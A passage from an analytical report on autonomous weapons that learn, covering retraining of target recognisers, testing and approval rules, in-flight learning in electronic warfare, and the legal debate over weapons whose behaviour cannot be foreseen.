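The original pictures don't show the new carrier, so the testers need pictures of it that were withheld from training, taken at different ranges, in dust and with the carrier partly hidden. They also need pictures of civilian vehicles that resemble it, such as fire engines and heavy lorries. The rarer the mistake the authority wants to rule out, the more pictures the testers need.

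The next tests use the munition's own processor, first in simulation and then in flight, with decoys and jamming. The satellite position check and the clock need only a short retest, because their code has not changed. The civilian abort needs a thorough retest because it relies on the retrained network, and training on carriers may have changed what that network recognises as a civilian.

Who signs off on a change depends on what the earlier approval covered. The table gives a reasonable reading of the American rules for three changes. The service must also arrange a legal review for each one.

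| Change | Tests to repeat or add | Who approves |
|---|---|---|
| Version 2 recognises the new carrier, and the approved target set is "armoured vehicles" | Old and new pictures, the civilian abort, flights with the installed model | The service's normal acquisition authority |
| The makers add unarmoured pick-up trucks, which are outside that set | All of the above, with many civilian pick-ups | The senior officials, before formal development and again before fielding |
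| The munition can now break off a dive and search again | Tests of the new transition, and perhaps new operational trials of the whole system | The normal authority, unless the change takes the weapon outside its earlier approval |

The second row shows why the wording of an approval matters. The engineering is nearly identical for a carrier and a pick-up, because people label pictures and run the same training program for both. But civilians drive pick-ups, so a munition that targets them poses a different legal and moral problem. If the senior officials had approved "enemy vehicles" instead of "armoured vehicles", a service could argue that the pick-up was already covered and did not need their further approval.

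The Pentagon's test office might not examine these releases closely. It approves test plans for major programmes and for others it chooses to oversee, and a cheap munition might be neither. The Department of Defense requires rigorous testing regardless of that oversight, so the service's own test organisation would then have to do it. Commanders must also use a weapon in ways consistent with its testing and certification. A unit that retrained the recogniser on a laptop near the front and loaded the new model would be breaking that rule, however good the model was.

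### Helsing's software-defined assurance

If a release needs weeks of tests and signatures, the enemy may have changed vehicles again before the release arrives. Helsing proposes to shorten this cycle by building the approval process into software. It calls this *software-defined assurance* and describes it as a continuous loop. Helsing uses *assurance* to mean all the work that establishes confidence that a system is fit for operational use, including qualification and certification.

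In that loop, a fielded system records what happens to it. The records supply data for the next update and show where the earlier assurance fell short or forces used the system in conditions no one had planned for. The makers update the software, test it automatically on a mixture of real, augmented and simulated data, and release the new version. They can limit each cycle to the conditions that matter at the time. The munition's makers might obtain approval for open country first and for villages several releases later. Until then, commanders would be barred from sending it near villages.

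Speed depends on having the tests ready in advance. Helsing wants lasting investment in simulators, datasets and standard descriptions of the conditions in which a system should work. The state would own and control these assets, although companies could build and maintain them. Pictures of the new troop carrier collected and labelled for the munition could then also be used to test another manufacturer's reconnaissance drone. Shared software infrastructure would trace the data behind each model and check that each release had met its requirements before deployment.

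Helsing also separates requirements that apply to any kind of software from those tied to one way of writing it. The duty to abort when civilians come into view applies whether a programmer wrote the behaviour or a network learned it, while a code coverage requirement makes sense only for hand-written rules. The company fears that authorities will add poorly defined new requirements for AI to old ones that don't fit. The concern seems fair, as long as authorities replace any requirement they drop with something at least as demanding.

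Helsing sells AI software for weapons and would profit from these changes. Its argument may still be right, but it is too optimistic in claiming that only the cost of computing limits the scale and frequency of automated tests. The tests also need new data, because rerunning them on the same pictures would add nothing. For a new troop carrier, someone must first obtain pictures of it and label them correctly, and a simulated carrier is only as accurate as the intelligence about the real one.

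Sharing these assets also conflicts somewhat with the American practice of withholding test data. Helsing wants the shared assets to help every industrial partner develop assured systems, but a test set that every partner can consult is no longer independent. The state could solve this by keeping one collection open to industry and another closed, though this would cost more.

Automated tests need checking too, particularly if an AI tool wrote them. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that since September 2026 a Pentagon instruction has required AI-generated code, including automated tests, to undergo the same sort of review as code written by people. A person must approve any AI-generated change to a safety-critical function. The instruction covers AI as a programming tool and doesn't settle how to approve a retrained recogniser.

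### Who will do the testing

The case for frequent retraining depends on someone having the staff, time and independence to test each release. Recent American policy gives reason to doubt this. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's operational test office cut to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader, about half its previous staff.

The cuts to this office matter more under the 2023 edition than they would have under the 2012 one. In 2023 the department replaced some fixed testing duties with whatever the office's director considers appropriate, and such judgments require people who know the system and have time to study it. A smaller office needn't mean fewer trials, since the services' own organisations carry out the tests and this office mostly oversees them.

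Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 added time pressure. It treated testing and certification delays as obstacles to remove and set up a board that can waive non-statutory requirements. It also set a goal of deploying the newest commercial AI models within 30 days of public release. That goal concerns general-purpose models more than target recognisers, but a service that wanted a quick release could cite the same priorities.

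A memorandum on counter-drone systems, which Hegseth signed on 28 September 2026, shows what faster weapon approval may look like. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, commanders should weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system. Approvers are to issue interim or time-limited approvals when tests indicate low or manageable risk, and lawyers should generally finish a weapon review within 10 days of receiving the information they need. The memorandum doesn't change the rules on how forces use these systems in operations.

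Time-limited approval suits the retraining approach well because it would let forces use a release in a restricted area once it has passed its regression tests, while further trials continue. Existing test results can also save work, provided they came from the same weapon.

The rule on repeated safety reviews is more troubling. The department's release, reproduced in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, rules out a second safety review for "the same system, configuration and use case", except where a significant modification has introduced a new hazard. A recogniser with new weights could reasonably count as a new configuration, which would allow a fresh review. If officials treat it as the same configuration, they have to decide whether retraining created a new hazard before the review that might reveal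 it, and they cannot see from the weights that three buses have changed label.

Testers' independence may also become a problem. On 30 September Hegseth launched Project Agincourt to create a military command for autonomous warfare by October 2027. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* describes a planned acquisition process that emphasises rapid testing and fielding, and a Senate bill that would give a similar command its own operational test authority. Congress has not yet adopted that provision. Testers inside such a command would know how troops use the weapons and could work quickly, but they would also report to the commander who wants the next release.

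In a letter of 19 October, quoted in MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*, the two officials leading the project promise that evidence from competitions, exercises and combat performance will decide which systems survive. Combat can show whether version 2 finds the new troop carrier, but it is much less reliable at showing what else version 2 attacks. Troops often can't reach the wreck to see what the munition hit, and any mistake they find has already destroyed a vehicle or killed someone.

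## The case for learning during the mission within fixed limits

Retraining between missions helps only later missions. If an enemy radar switches to a signal that no one has recorded, the aircraft it is tracking has to respond using the software already on board. Some engineers therefore want weapons to learn during the mission, provided people have fixed in advance what may change and by how much.

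Advocates of learning during the mission find their best examples in electronic warfare, where a library of known signals is little help against a reprogrammed radar. DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, expects future radars to adapt to interference by themselves. *Outsmarting Agile Adversaries in the Electromagnetic Spectrum*, a RAND study by Vedula, Tingstad and colleagues (2023), concluded that US Air Force systems must be able to reprogram within seconds to minutes to counter the most advanced threats. Karen Haigh, who co-wrote a textbook on AI in electronic warfare, says in Shephard Media's *Fast decisions from cognitive electronic warfare technology may be crucial* that an unfamiliar transmitter can be lethal in less than a minute.

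No team can label recordings, retrain a network and test it in that time, and a weapon out of radio contact couldn't receive the new version anyway. The case for learning during the mission is weaker when changes are slower. The Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge* describes a scenario in which an enemy puts tyres on its tanks so that sensors no longer recognise them, and argues that forces should sometimes update their weapons within hours. A well-prepared ground station might be able to make such updates between missions.

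Supporters also point out that a weapon that can't learn will repeat its mistakes. Haigh told *FTCN Replay* (2026), from the electronic warfare trade magazine JED, that she wants a system to detect that a countermeasure failed and try something else next time.

### Four degrees of change

Learning during a mission can range from adjusting a setting to adding a class of target. The table lists four degrees of change, with invented examples.

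| What changes | In a jamming aircraft | In the loitering munition | What testers can examine beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| A parameter, within a qualified range | The timing of its pulses | Its search altitude, between 600 and 1,000 metres | The limits and a sample of settings between them |
| The choice among qualified tactics | Noise or false echoes | An approach from the north or the east | Every tactic on the list |
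| The network's parameters | It learns to recognise a new radar signal | It learns what tanks look like under a new cover | The learning procedure, but not the network it will produce |
| What may be attacked | A new class of transmitter becomes a missile target | Pick-up trucks become targets | Nothing, until command has chosen the new target |

Even tuning can be hard to test, because settings interact. Three parameters with ten settings each have 1,000 combinations. According to Haigh (2026) in *Cognitive RF Systems*, a single radio transceiver has more than 1,000 controllable parameters, so testers can try only a tiny share of the combinations.

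Updating a network is a bigger step than choosing a tactic, and the goals of DARPA's SAIL-ON programme help explain why. According to *Teaching AI Systems to Adapt to Dynamic Environments* (ASDNews, 2019), the programme aimed to develop AI systems that recognise that the world has changed, characterise the change, adapt their response, and then update their model of the world. A jammer that switches to another tested tactic has adapted its response, but it needs new network weights only if its model of the world must also change.

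In electronic warfare, Haigh defends the first three degrees. She wants systems to revise their plans, use reinforcement learning to choose actions, and retrain part of a network in flight. Vedula and colleagues also recommend working towards aircraft that learn and reprogram in flight. Neither argues that a weapon should change what it may attack. Under the French Defence Ethics Committee's guideline G5, only the chain of command may change the targets of a mission in progress.

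It is hard to stop network updates from affecting the limit on targets, because a retrained recogniser may start to classify buses as armoured vehicles. Learning to choose among qualified tactics avoids this problem if the recogniser stays frozen, so it is the easiest kind of learning to defend.

### Adaptive electronic warfare since 2010

In 2010 DARPA invited proposals for Behavioral Learning for Adaptive Electronic Warfare, or BLADE. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA pursues electronic warfare machine learning technology* (2010), the agency wanted equipment that would learn in the field to jam new radio threats, including the mobile phones that set off roadside bombs, without waiting for laboratory technicians. In *BLADE*, DARPA's summary of the completed programme, the system is meant to characterise a new threat, produce a countermeasure, and judge from changes in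 the threat's transmissions whether the countermeasure worked.

Lockheed Martin tested the software in flight. ExecutiveBiz's *DARPA, Lockheed Demo Cognitive Electronic Warfare System* (2016) reports that it ran on Raytheon equipment aboard a modified Piper Navajo, a small aircraft that collected signals from military radios, mobile phones and data links. Lockheed Martin (2016) claimed that the system countered advanced threats in "minutes, not months". That would be a large improvement on laboratory work, but the claim includes no success rate for the countermeasures.

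A sister programme, Adaptive Radar Countermeasures (ARC), applied the idea to radars. Mönch's *DARPA’s Adaptive Radar Countermeasures (ARC) project* quotes BAE Systems' programme manager as saying that the system had countered advanced threats in a "closed-loop test environment", presumably one where the simulated radar reacts to the jamming. The next step was to test it against the most advanced radars in the American inventory. DARPA extended the contract by $13.3 million in November 2016, according to BAE Systems' *DARPA extends cognitive electronic warfare development contract* (2016).

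Paul Tilghman, a DARPA manager who spoke about both programmes in AFCEA's *Smarter AI for Electronic Warfare*, thought that electronic warfare systems could be fully autonomous "within the right constrained profile". He argued that nobody was asking AI to control a lethal system, that a bad decision could be corrected almost immediately, and that the alternative was very risky.

His argument works best for equipment that only jams. The US Navy's EA-18G Growler also helps to destroy missile batteries, and its receiver identifies and locates enemy transmitters. If a learned update caused the receiver to misidentify a radar and a crew fired a missile at it, nobody could correct the mistake. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Major avionics upgrades to Navy EA-18G Growler electronic warfare (EW) jet* (2026) reports that an upgrade will use machine learning to detect and counter unfamiliar transmitters.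 This doesn't show that the Growler will learn in flight, because a frozen model might also handle signals that were not in its training data.

Other recent announcements also leave it unclear whether the software learns during the mission. L3Harris (2026) reports a July flight test with the company Shield AI in which drones detected, analysed and responded to electromagnetic threats without human intervention. Software that never changes could also do this. Lockheed Martin's *How AI is Training Radars on Emerging Drone Threats* (2026) claims that Aegis, a naval combat system, "learns from every mission", which could easily describe retraining after each mission.

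As of October 2026, there appears to be no public confirmation that any fielded weapon updates its network's parameters during a mission. Such a weapon may still exist, since armed forces would have good reasons to keep the capability secret.

Fast adaptation doesn't always need learning. *Cognitive Non-Coherent Jamming Techniques for Frequency Selective Attacks* (2025) presents a jammer that finds friendly transmitters and computes a signal with gaps at their frequencies. In the paper's results, the signal weakened the enemy radar without disrupting friendly equipment. The signal changes, but the rule to protect friendly frequencies stays fixed. The rule still depends on perception, because the system leaves no gap for a transmitter it fails to detect. The paper proposes AI for that perception stage as future work, so a learned component could decide which transmitters the rule protects.

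### A trustworthy signal of success

To learn which tactic works, a weapon must measure whether its last attempt succeeded. BLADE and ARC were meant to do this by observing the threat. If a radar stops tracking an aircraft after the jamming starts, the jamming may have worked. But the crew may also have switched the radar off for another reason, or be pretending that the jamming worked. Haigh said in the JED interview that armed forces have long been weak at checking whether their actions had the intended effect.

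A munition has more trouble observing the result of its strike, because the explosion destroys its camera. A second munition could watch the first one strike, but the makers would still have to define success. If success means "the vehicle burned", a burning ambulance counts as a success and the weapon learns to attack more vehicles like it.

### Enough examples

Suppose a jamming aircraft has two qualified tactics, A and B, and tries each one five times. A succeeds three times and B once, so the system drops B. Let *p*_A and *p*_B be the true success rates, which nobody knows. A *uniform prior* treats every rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely at the start. After these results, the probability density of *p*_A is proportional to *p*_A³(1 − *p*_A)², with one factor for each success and failure. For B, it is proportional to *p*_B(1 − *p*_B)⁴. Integrating over all the pairs of rates in which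 A's is higher gives

P(*p*_A > *p*_B) = 29/33 ≈ 88%.

Ten engagements therefore leave a 12% chance that the system has dropped the better tactic.

That figure assumes that the aircraft read every result correctly. If it misread one result for each tactic, both tactics could actually have had two successes, and the evidence would favour neither. The calculation also assumes that the success rates stayed the same, but the reason for learning during the mission was that the enemy changes. If the enemy adapts after the fifth engagement, the earlier results become misleading.

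If A and B were each tried ten times and succeeded in the same proportions, with six successes for A and two for B, the chance of error would fall to 4%. Evidence from before the mission can have the same effect. Suppose trials had already produced three successes in five for A and one in five for B, and those trials were as informative as combat. Adding the results of the ten engagements would then bring the totals to six successes in ten for A and two in ten for B.

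Haigh wants systems that can learn from a single observation by combining data with physics and engineering expertise, because a rare threat may kill before the system can observe it again. John Davies, a DARPA manager, said in a talk at WiSec (2022), a conference on wireless security, that he hoped methods that learn from few samples would make radio systems more robust in environments that are hard to specify during design. But such prior knowledge is least reliable in those environments, so a system that relies on it heavily may be slow to notice a real change.

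The system could keep using B in 12% of later engagements and use A in the other 88%, then revise those shares as results arrive. This would make a wrong early choice easier to correct. Since both tactics have passed qualification, a wrong choice wastes attempts but doesn't leave the weapon running untested behaviour. The waste can still be serious. If the true success rates are 60% for A and 20% for B, five attempts with B instead of A produce two fewer successes on average, and each failure may leave a radar tracking the aircraft.

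A loitering munition explodes in its first attack, so it can't collect ten results. Fifty munitions could pool their results over a local radio link, but one false lesson could then spread to all of them. Under guideline G8 of the French opinion, a partially autonomous weapon can't give another one a mission outside the initial framework unless the chain of command has validated it. The guideline would presumably still allow the munitions to share data on which direction of approach works best.

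### Exploration and its cost

Trying an action to find out what it does is called *exploration* in reinforcement learning. In a simulator a bad attempt is harmless, while over a battlefield it may kill someone. Research on *safe exploration* looks for ways to limit the harm. One common formulation gives each action a cost as well as a reward, and looks for a policy π, a rule for choosing actions, that solves

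maximise E[reward under π], subject to E[cost under π] ≤ *c*.

For the munition, the cost might be 1 for a mission in which it leaves its square and 0 otherwise. E is the expected value, so *c* = 0.001 permits an average of one breach per thousand missions. The program may also break the limit while it is still learning which actions incur a cost. A more cautious method starts with actions known to be safe and gradually adds others. Applied strictly, this is close to choosing among qualified tactics.

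Radar may be a better place to explore, because each attempt uses few resources. *Learning an Opponent-aware Anti-jamming Strategy via Online Convex Optimization* (2026) studies a radar that learns which frequencies to use from live interaction with a jammer, without knowing beforehand how the jammer behaves. In online convex optimisation, a system makes a series of choices, and its *regret* is how much worse it did in total than the best single strategy chosen in hindsight. Under suitable assumptions, standard methods keep total regret after *T* rounds below a constant times √*T*, so the limit on average regret shrinks in proportion to 1/√*T*. That factor is about 0.32 after ten rounds and 0.01 after 10,000. A radar that can change frequency from pulse to pulse may complete 10,000 rounds quickly, which is far more attempts than a system could learn from by firing warheads in one battle.

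Much of this work is at an early stage. *Advances in Anti-Deception Jamming Strategies for Radar Systems* (2025) describes "metacognitive" radar, which balances trying new strategies against using familiar ones, and notes that its potential against deception jamming is still unexplored.

### Computing power and forgetting

Learning in flight also takes computing power. Haigh gives the example of a radio system that may receive a petabyte of data a minute. A small drone has limited power and may have no connection to a data centre. Couture (2026), who works for the vendor Parry Labs, argues in *Realizing cognitive EW in a single VPX slot* that three kinds of processor now fit on one standard military card and let equipment adapt to threats it first meets during a mission. Haigh doubts that AI always needs such powerful hardware, because engineers can fit the model to the device.

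Her own proposal, like the retraining cycle that Courtat and colleagues describe, changes only a small part of the network. Engineers freeze everything except the last layer, which turns the network's internal measurements into a score for each class. If there are 512 measurements and 20 classes, that layer has 512 × 20 = 10,240 weights, about 0.05% of a network with 20 million.

This saves computing power and limits *forgetting*, the loss of earlier abilities when a network trains on new examples. Training only reduces errors on the examples the network receives, so old abilities can be lost unless the method protects them. The field of *continual learning* studies how to train on new material without this loss.

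The arithmetic of the last layer shows which old abilities are in danger. Let φ(*x*) be the 512 measurements that the frozen layers produce for a signal *x*. In an ordinary training step on a new signal *x*_new, the score of an older signal *x* for a given class changes in proportion to

φ(*x*_new) · φ(*x*),

which multiplies the two lists of measurements item by item and adds up the results. An old signal with no measurements in common with the new one keeps its score. One that closely resembles it may shift a great deal. Haigh's method therefore protects distant cases well but can still confuse a hostile radar with a civilian one that looks similar.

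Engineers can reduce forgetting further by mixing stored old examples into the training, which takes memory and could give an enemy useful data if the aircraft crashes. Another method, elastic weight consolidation, trains the network to minimise

L_new(*w*) + λ Σ F_i(*w*_i − *w*⁰_i)².

Here L_new is the error on the new examples, *w*⁰_i is the old value of weight i, and F_i estimates how much the earlier performance depended on that weight. The number λ sets how strongly the training resists change. A large λ preserves old behaviour but makes it harder to learn from the new examples. Neither method guarantees that the system will label every school bus as it did before.

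### False data from the enemy

*Bridging Digital Deception and Physical Fidelity* (2026) describes how small alterations to a jamming signal can make a radar's recognition network misclassify it with high confidence, so that the radar misidentifies a target or loses track of it. According to the paper, existing attack methods work poorly in practice because transmission and the receiver's processing distort the alterations. A successful attack would cause errors in a frozen network for as long as the signal lasts, but if the network also trains on the signal, the errors may continue after the transmission ends.

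Indian Defense News' *Indian Army Accelerates Cognitive EW Revolution Via iDEX* (2026) describes a call for electronic warfare systems that learn in real time. It lists spoofed signals that poison training data among the technical obstacles. In the two-tactic example, an enemy could poison the data without accessing the network. Faking one failure for A and one success for B would turn a three-to-one result into a two-two tie.

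Haigh told JED that diverse data are the most effective protection. In a 2017 experiment, sticky notes on stop signs fooled a recogniser, and she blamed a narrow training set. Her advice to use diverse data is sound for training before the mission, but a weapon that learns from a handful of new signals can't have diverse data about them. She also suggested homomorphic encryption, which keeps data encrypted while a computer processes them. This stops an enemy from reading the data but doesn't help when a false signal arrives through the antenna.

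Some simpler precautions would help. The software could reject signals that imply something physically impossible, such as a tank moving at 900 km/h, and limit how much one example can change the weights. A patient enemy could still send plausible signals, so the weapon also needs a check on the updated model.

### Accepting the update

The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* takes the stricter reading of the American directive, under which machine learning can change a system's operating state. Under that reading, a munition that retrained its recogniser in flight would have to stop and go back for testing. Haigh proposes that testers validate the learning process instead of the final model, because the model will change after deployment.

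Her proposal suggests a strong reply to the argument for freezing the original weights, *w*₀. Suppose engineers freeze the learning rule A instead. After signals *x*₁ to *x*_t, the weights are

*w*_t = A(*w*₀; *x*₁, …, *x*_t).

If the learning rule is deterministic, the weapon's output is a fixed function of all the inputs it has received. Testers can run the starting weights and learning rule through many simulated missions and measure how the weapon behaves after learning. This would give them evidence about the procedure that will select targets, even without seeing the final weights.

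A network that learns during the mission has too many possible histories to test them all. If there were only 100 kinds of signal, testers of a frozen network could try all 100. A network that learns from ten signals in sequence could receive any of 100¹⁰, or 10²⁰, sequences. Testers can sample only a small fraction of these, and the enemy has some control over which one the weapon receives.

An onboard acceptance test would cover part of the gap. The munition could keep using the old network until the new one had correctly labelled stored images of buses, ambulances and tanks, and discard the update if it made any new mistake. A stricter rule would let the munition attack only when both networks label the vehicle as armoured. On any given picture, learning could then make the munition hold fire, but could never make it attack something the qualified network would not have labelled as armoured.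 This would help if the enemy began driving tractors that looked like tanks, but the munition still could not attack tanks that the old network fails to recognise under a new camouflage cover. A separate safety monitor could enforce the limits on area and time.

### Records, return and command's consent

The weapon should record each update, the data that led to it and the results of the acceptance check. With Haigh's method, these records can be small. At four bytes per weight, a last layer of 10,240 weights takes about 41 kilobytes, so 1,000 versions take about 41 megabytes, plus storage for the signals. A jamming aircraft can bring the record back, but a munition would have to transmit it before impact and may have no link.

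The aircraft should also carry the last qualified version and revert to it when a check fails. Reverting after every mission would stop small changes from accumulating over months. Engineers could then study the record and decide which lessons to include in the next off-line release. Reverting can't undo an attack, so it is much more useful for a jammer than for a munition.

Finally, command has to consent to learning during the mission. The French committee acknowledges that a weapon that adapts in an emergency can bring a tactical advantage, but warns that it may depart from doctrine. Guideline G9 does not specify the conditions for such learning. Before launch, the commander would need to know which component may learn, which tactics or settings it may use, how long it may learn, and when the weapon must return to its qualified version.

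Haigh considers bureaucracy a bigger obstacle than technology. Her examples include slow procurement and contracting, and the difficulty of getting permission to share data. Armed forces could remove all of these obstacles and still lack a good test of the learning procedure. A commander could reasonably let a jamming aircraft choose among tested tactics, because the commander knows every tactic on the list. A commander who let a munition update its recogniser would have to accept a network that doesn't exist yet and that will learn partly from what the enemy shows it.

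## The case for excluding weapons whose learned behaviour cannot be foreseen

Some states, lawyers and humanitarian organisations think a commander may not lawfully launch a munition that updates its own recogniser in flight, however well the learning procedure performed in trials. Some of them object to any learned weapon whose effects its users can't foresee, even one with frozen weights. Their objection is based on what a person has to know before launching an attack, whereas France rejects fully autonomous weapons largely on chain-of-command grounds.

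### What the commander has to foresee

The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, has three main rules for attacks. *Distinction* requires attackers to direct force only at combatants and military objectives. *Proportionality* forbids attacks in which the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. *Precaution* requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify the target and spare civilians, and to call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful. These duties bind people, such as the officer who launches a munition, rather than the munition itself.

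An officer who fires a guided missile usually applies the rules to a target someone has picked, but the commander of the hypothetical loitering munition has picked only a class of target, a square and a half hour. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes this body of law, argues in its position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) that each strike is an attack that begins when a human activates the weapon, because no human intervenes after that. The commander therefore has to judge, before launch, every strike the munition might make in the square during those 30 minutes, allowing for foreseeable changes such as a column of refugees arriving.

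Let *X* be all the scenes the camera could reasonably encounter on that mission. With a frozen recogniser, the commander needs good grounds to believe that, for any scene *x* in *X*, the output f(*x*; *w*₀) would not lead to an unlawful strike. If the munition learns in flight, the commander also has to consider every history of inputs that could have come before each scene. A shorter mission over empty desert makes *X* smaller, but the commander of a munition that learns must still consider the possible histories before each remaining scene.

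How much foresight the law requires is less clear. Cottier (2023), in *Emergence of lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS)*, a report for the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly, asks that users be able to "reasonably foresee" how a weapon will react, since otherwise they can't adjust or cancel its effects. Cottier also assigns the state that uses the weapon a particular responsibility to test its predictability and reliability in advance. A well-tested weapon with learned behaviour could meet this standard.

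### The Red Cross position

In May 2021 the ICRC recommended that states adopt new binding rules on autonomous weapons. The rules would prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects "cannot be sufficiently understood, predicted and explained", and any designed or used to apply force against people. For other autonomous weapons, the ICRC proposed limits on targets, duration, area and scale, on use where civilians are present, and on operation without human supervision.

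The invented munition attacks vehicles, so it might fall outside the prohibition on targeting people, although most armoured vehicles have a crew. It would be hard to use within the limits the ICRC suggests, which would allow such weapons only where there are no civilians, because command gave it an abort function in case civilians appeared. The ICRC adds in the 2026 paper that such a technical feature doesn't by itself satisfy the commander's duty of precaution.

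The prohibition on unpredictable weapons is harder to apply. The ICRC (2019) had earlier called the consequences of all autonomous weapons unpredictable, because the user is uncertain about the specific target and about when and where the strike will happen. This is true even of landmines, which the ICRC regards as rudimentary autonomous weapons. A pressure mine is easy to explain, but the soldier who lays it doesn't know who will step on it, so understanding how a weapon works isn't enough to make its effects foreseeable. States restricted mines in 1980 and tightened the rules in 1996, and most then banned anti-personnel mines in 1997.

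Users of a neural network also may not know how it will respond to a given scene. The ICRC's wording is "understood, predicted and explained", and the "and" seems to exclude a weapon that fails on any one of the three. Testers can estimate how often a frozen recogniser mislabels a bus, but nobody can explain from 20 million weights why it scored one vehicle 0.93. On a strict reading, the 2021 wording would therefore exclude nearly every neural network that selects targets, regardless of when it learned. The word "sufficiently" allows a milder reading, under which good test evidence and a narrow mission might be enough, but the ICRC hasn't said how much is sufficient.

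The ICRC is firmer about weapons that keep learning after launch. In its 2026 paper, it warns that machine learning may change how a weapon functions once an attack has begun, so that the weapon applies force in ways its user didn't foresee. It concludes that such weapons would "likely be indiscriminate by nature", though the paper's summary uses the weaker "potentially". Customary law prohibits weapons that are indiscriminate by nature, so if the stronger wording is right, a munition that retrains its recogniser in flight is probably already illegal.

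### Artillery as a comparison

Artillery is lawful, although commanders know its performance only as probabilities. The ICRC's reasoning about complex swarms therefore needs care. The ICRC observes that people can know the performance of such systems only as probability distributions, and it doubts that a commander could reasonably anticipate their effects on that basis.

Suppose half of a gun's shells land within 100 metres of the aim point. Under the usual bell-shaped model of error, the share that lands more than *r* metres away is

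2^(−(*r*/100)²).

For 300 metres this is 2⁻⁹, or about 0.2%. A gunner can't foresee where the next shell will land, but can choose an aim point with no houses within 300 metres and so reduce the risk to about one shell in 500.

Now suppose a recogniser mislabels 0.2% of the civilian vehicles it scans. The number is the same as the gun's, but a bus mislabelled as a tank may be 6 km from the nearest tank. The commander can't lower the risk by moving an aim point, only by choosing a square with fewer civilian vehicles in it, which is presumably why the ICRC so strongly emphasises keeping these weapons away from civilians. The figures also differ in how long they stay valid. The gun's dispersion changes with wear and weather, which crews can measure, while the recogniser's error rate depends on which vehicles and disguises are in the square.

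So probability alone is a poor reason to exclude a weapon. A better reason is that the commander has no trustworthy estimate of the probabilities, or has one but can't act on it. This may not exclude a frozen recogniser that has been through extensive trials and is used in similar conditions, but it probably excludes a network that will learn from whatever the enemy shows it.

### China's criterion of evolution

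China also made learning part of its case against autonomous weapons, but its approach leads to a far smaller ban. Taddeo and Blanchard (2022), in *A Comparative Analysis of the Definitions of Autonomous Weapons Systems*, quote the five basic characteristics that China gave in 2018 for the weapons it had in mind:

- lethality;
- autonomy, meaning no human intervention or control during the entire task;
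- impossibility of termination once the weapon has started;
- indiscriminate effect, meaning that it kills and maims regardless of conditions and targets;
- evolution, meaning that through interaction with its environment it can learn by itself and expand its functions "in a way exceeding human expectations".

If a weapon must have all five characteristics, almost no weapon qualifies. The loitering munition would not qualify even if it learned in flight to attack buses. It would be lethal, operate without human control, and arguably have evolved beyond expectations. But a clock ends its mission after half an hour, and there may be a radio command to abort, so it can be stopped. It would also still distinguish between targets, however badly. A manufacturer could keep any learning weapon outside the definition by fitting an off switch, and a weapon that killed regardless of its target would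 already be unlawful.

Evolution is hard to apply even as a separate criterion. Learning that the designers planned for doesn't exceed human expectations, so a munition that learned to recognise a new camouflage cover, as intended, would presumably be acceptable. Whether it had also learned something nobody expected might become clear only after an attack. To apply the criterion before fielding, an inspector would have to ask whether the weapon *could* learn something unexpected, and that might rule out most on-line learning in weapons. China's wording doesn't settle whether the criterion covers any weapon that could learn something unexpected or only one that has.

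France took a similar approach in 2016. It described lethal autonomous weapons as future systems that would probably need to teach themselves, because nobody could program every battlefield situation in advance. It said this would make them unpredictable. Taddeo and Blanchard object to definitions of this sort because a government can promise to ban weapons that don't exist without restricting those under development. The criticism is fair, but a narrow ban may still be worthwhile if it keeps a weapon from being built. The ICRC gives the example of blinding lasers, which states prohibited before anyone had fielded them.

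### What a legal weapons review examines

Without a new treaty, the main check on whether a weapon with learned behaviour is lawful is the legal review that Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires. The reviewer considers the weapon's normal or expected use, so a munition does not fail merely because somebody could aim it at a hospital.

A reviewer of the invented munition would check that the warhead breaks no specific ban and does not cause unnecessary suffering, and then whether the weapon is indiscriminate by nature. According to the ICRC, that depends on the target profile, the accuracy of the sensors, the reliability of the software that triggers the strike, and the accuracy of the strike. The profile "armoured vehicle" could fail even if the recogniser worked perfectly, since some armoured vehicles are ambulances. The ICRC also holds that the reviewer must be able to understand,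 predict and explain the weapon, because otherwise the reviewer cannot judge how it will behave in use.

The ICRC considers a new review necessary when a modification changes a weapon's function or effects. It expressly includes changes caused by machine learning that affect how the weapon selects or engages targets. Version 2 of the recogniser, retrained to include a new troop carrier, would need a new review. A lawyer could probably do this quickly by reading the regression tests and concentrating on the three newly mislabelled buses.

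On-line learning doesn't fit this procedure. If 50 munitions each update their recogniser once a minute for half an hour, they produce 1,500 new versions. Even if each review took only the ten days that the Pentagon now generally allows for a counter-drone weapon, nobody could review every version individually, and the missions would be over before the first review started. The munitions would therefore attack with software that no lawyer has examined, unless the original review covered the learning procedure and everything it could produce.

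Lawyers have proposed several ways to adapt reviews. Vincent Boulanin and Maaike Verbruggen's *Article 36 Reviews* (2017), a study for the Stockholm institute SIPRI, emphasises testing and advises states to begin the review early, while engineers can still change the design. Netta Goussac's *Safety net or tangled web* (2019) calls for states to review some AI software that informs targeting decisions even when it isn't itself a weapon, which might include a tool that labels radar signals for an analyst. In *The Utility of Weapons Reviews in Addressing Concerns Raised by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2023), Damian Copeland, Rain Liivoja and Lauren Sanders argue that a review has to cover the rules on targeting as well as the rules on weapons, because the machine performs functions that the targeting rules govern.

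A SIPRI report that Goussac co-wrote describes procurement as the stage at which states put such duties into practice. According to a summary by UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, this is when states specify how people and machines will interact and carry out legal reviews and assurance. That suits retraining between missions, since a contract can require test results with every release. For learning in flight, a contract could fix which layers may change and what the acceptance test must include, but the reviewer couldn't tell from those terms what the network will learn.

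Another weakness of reviews is that each state reviews its own weapons, and secrecy often stops others from checking the result. Better methods won't fix this. The ICRC regards reviews as essential, but not as a substitute for limits agreed between states.

### The negotiations in Geneva

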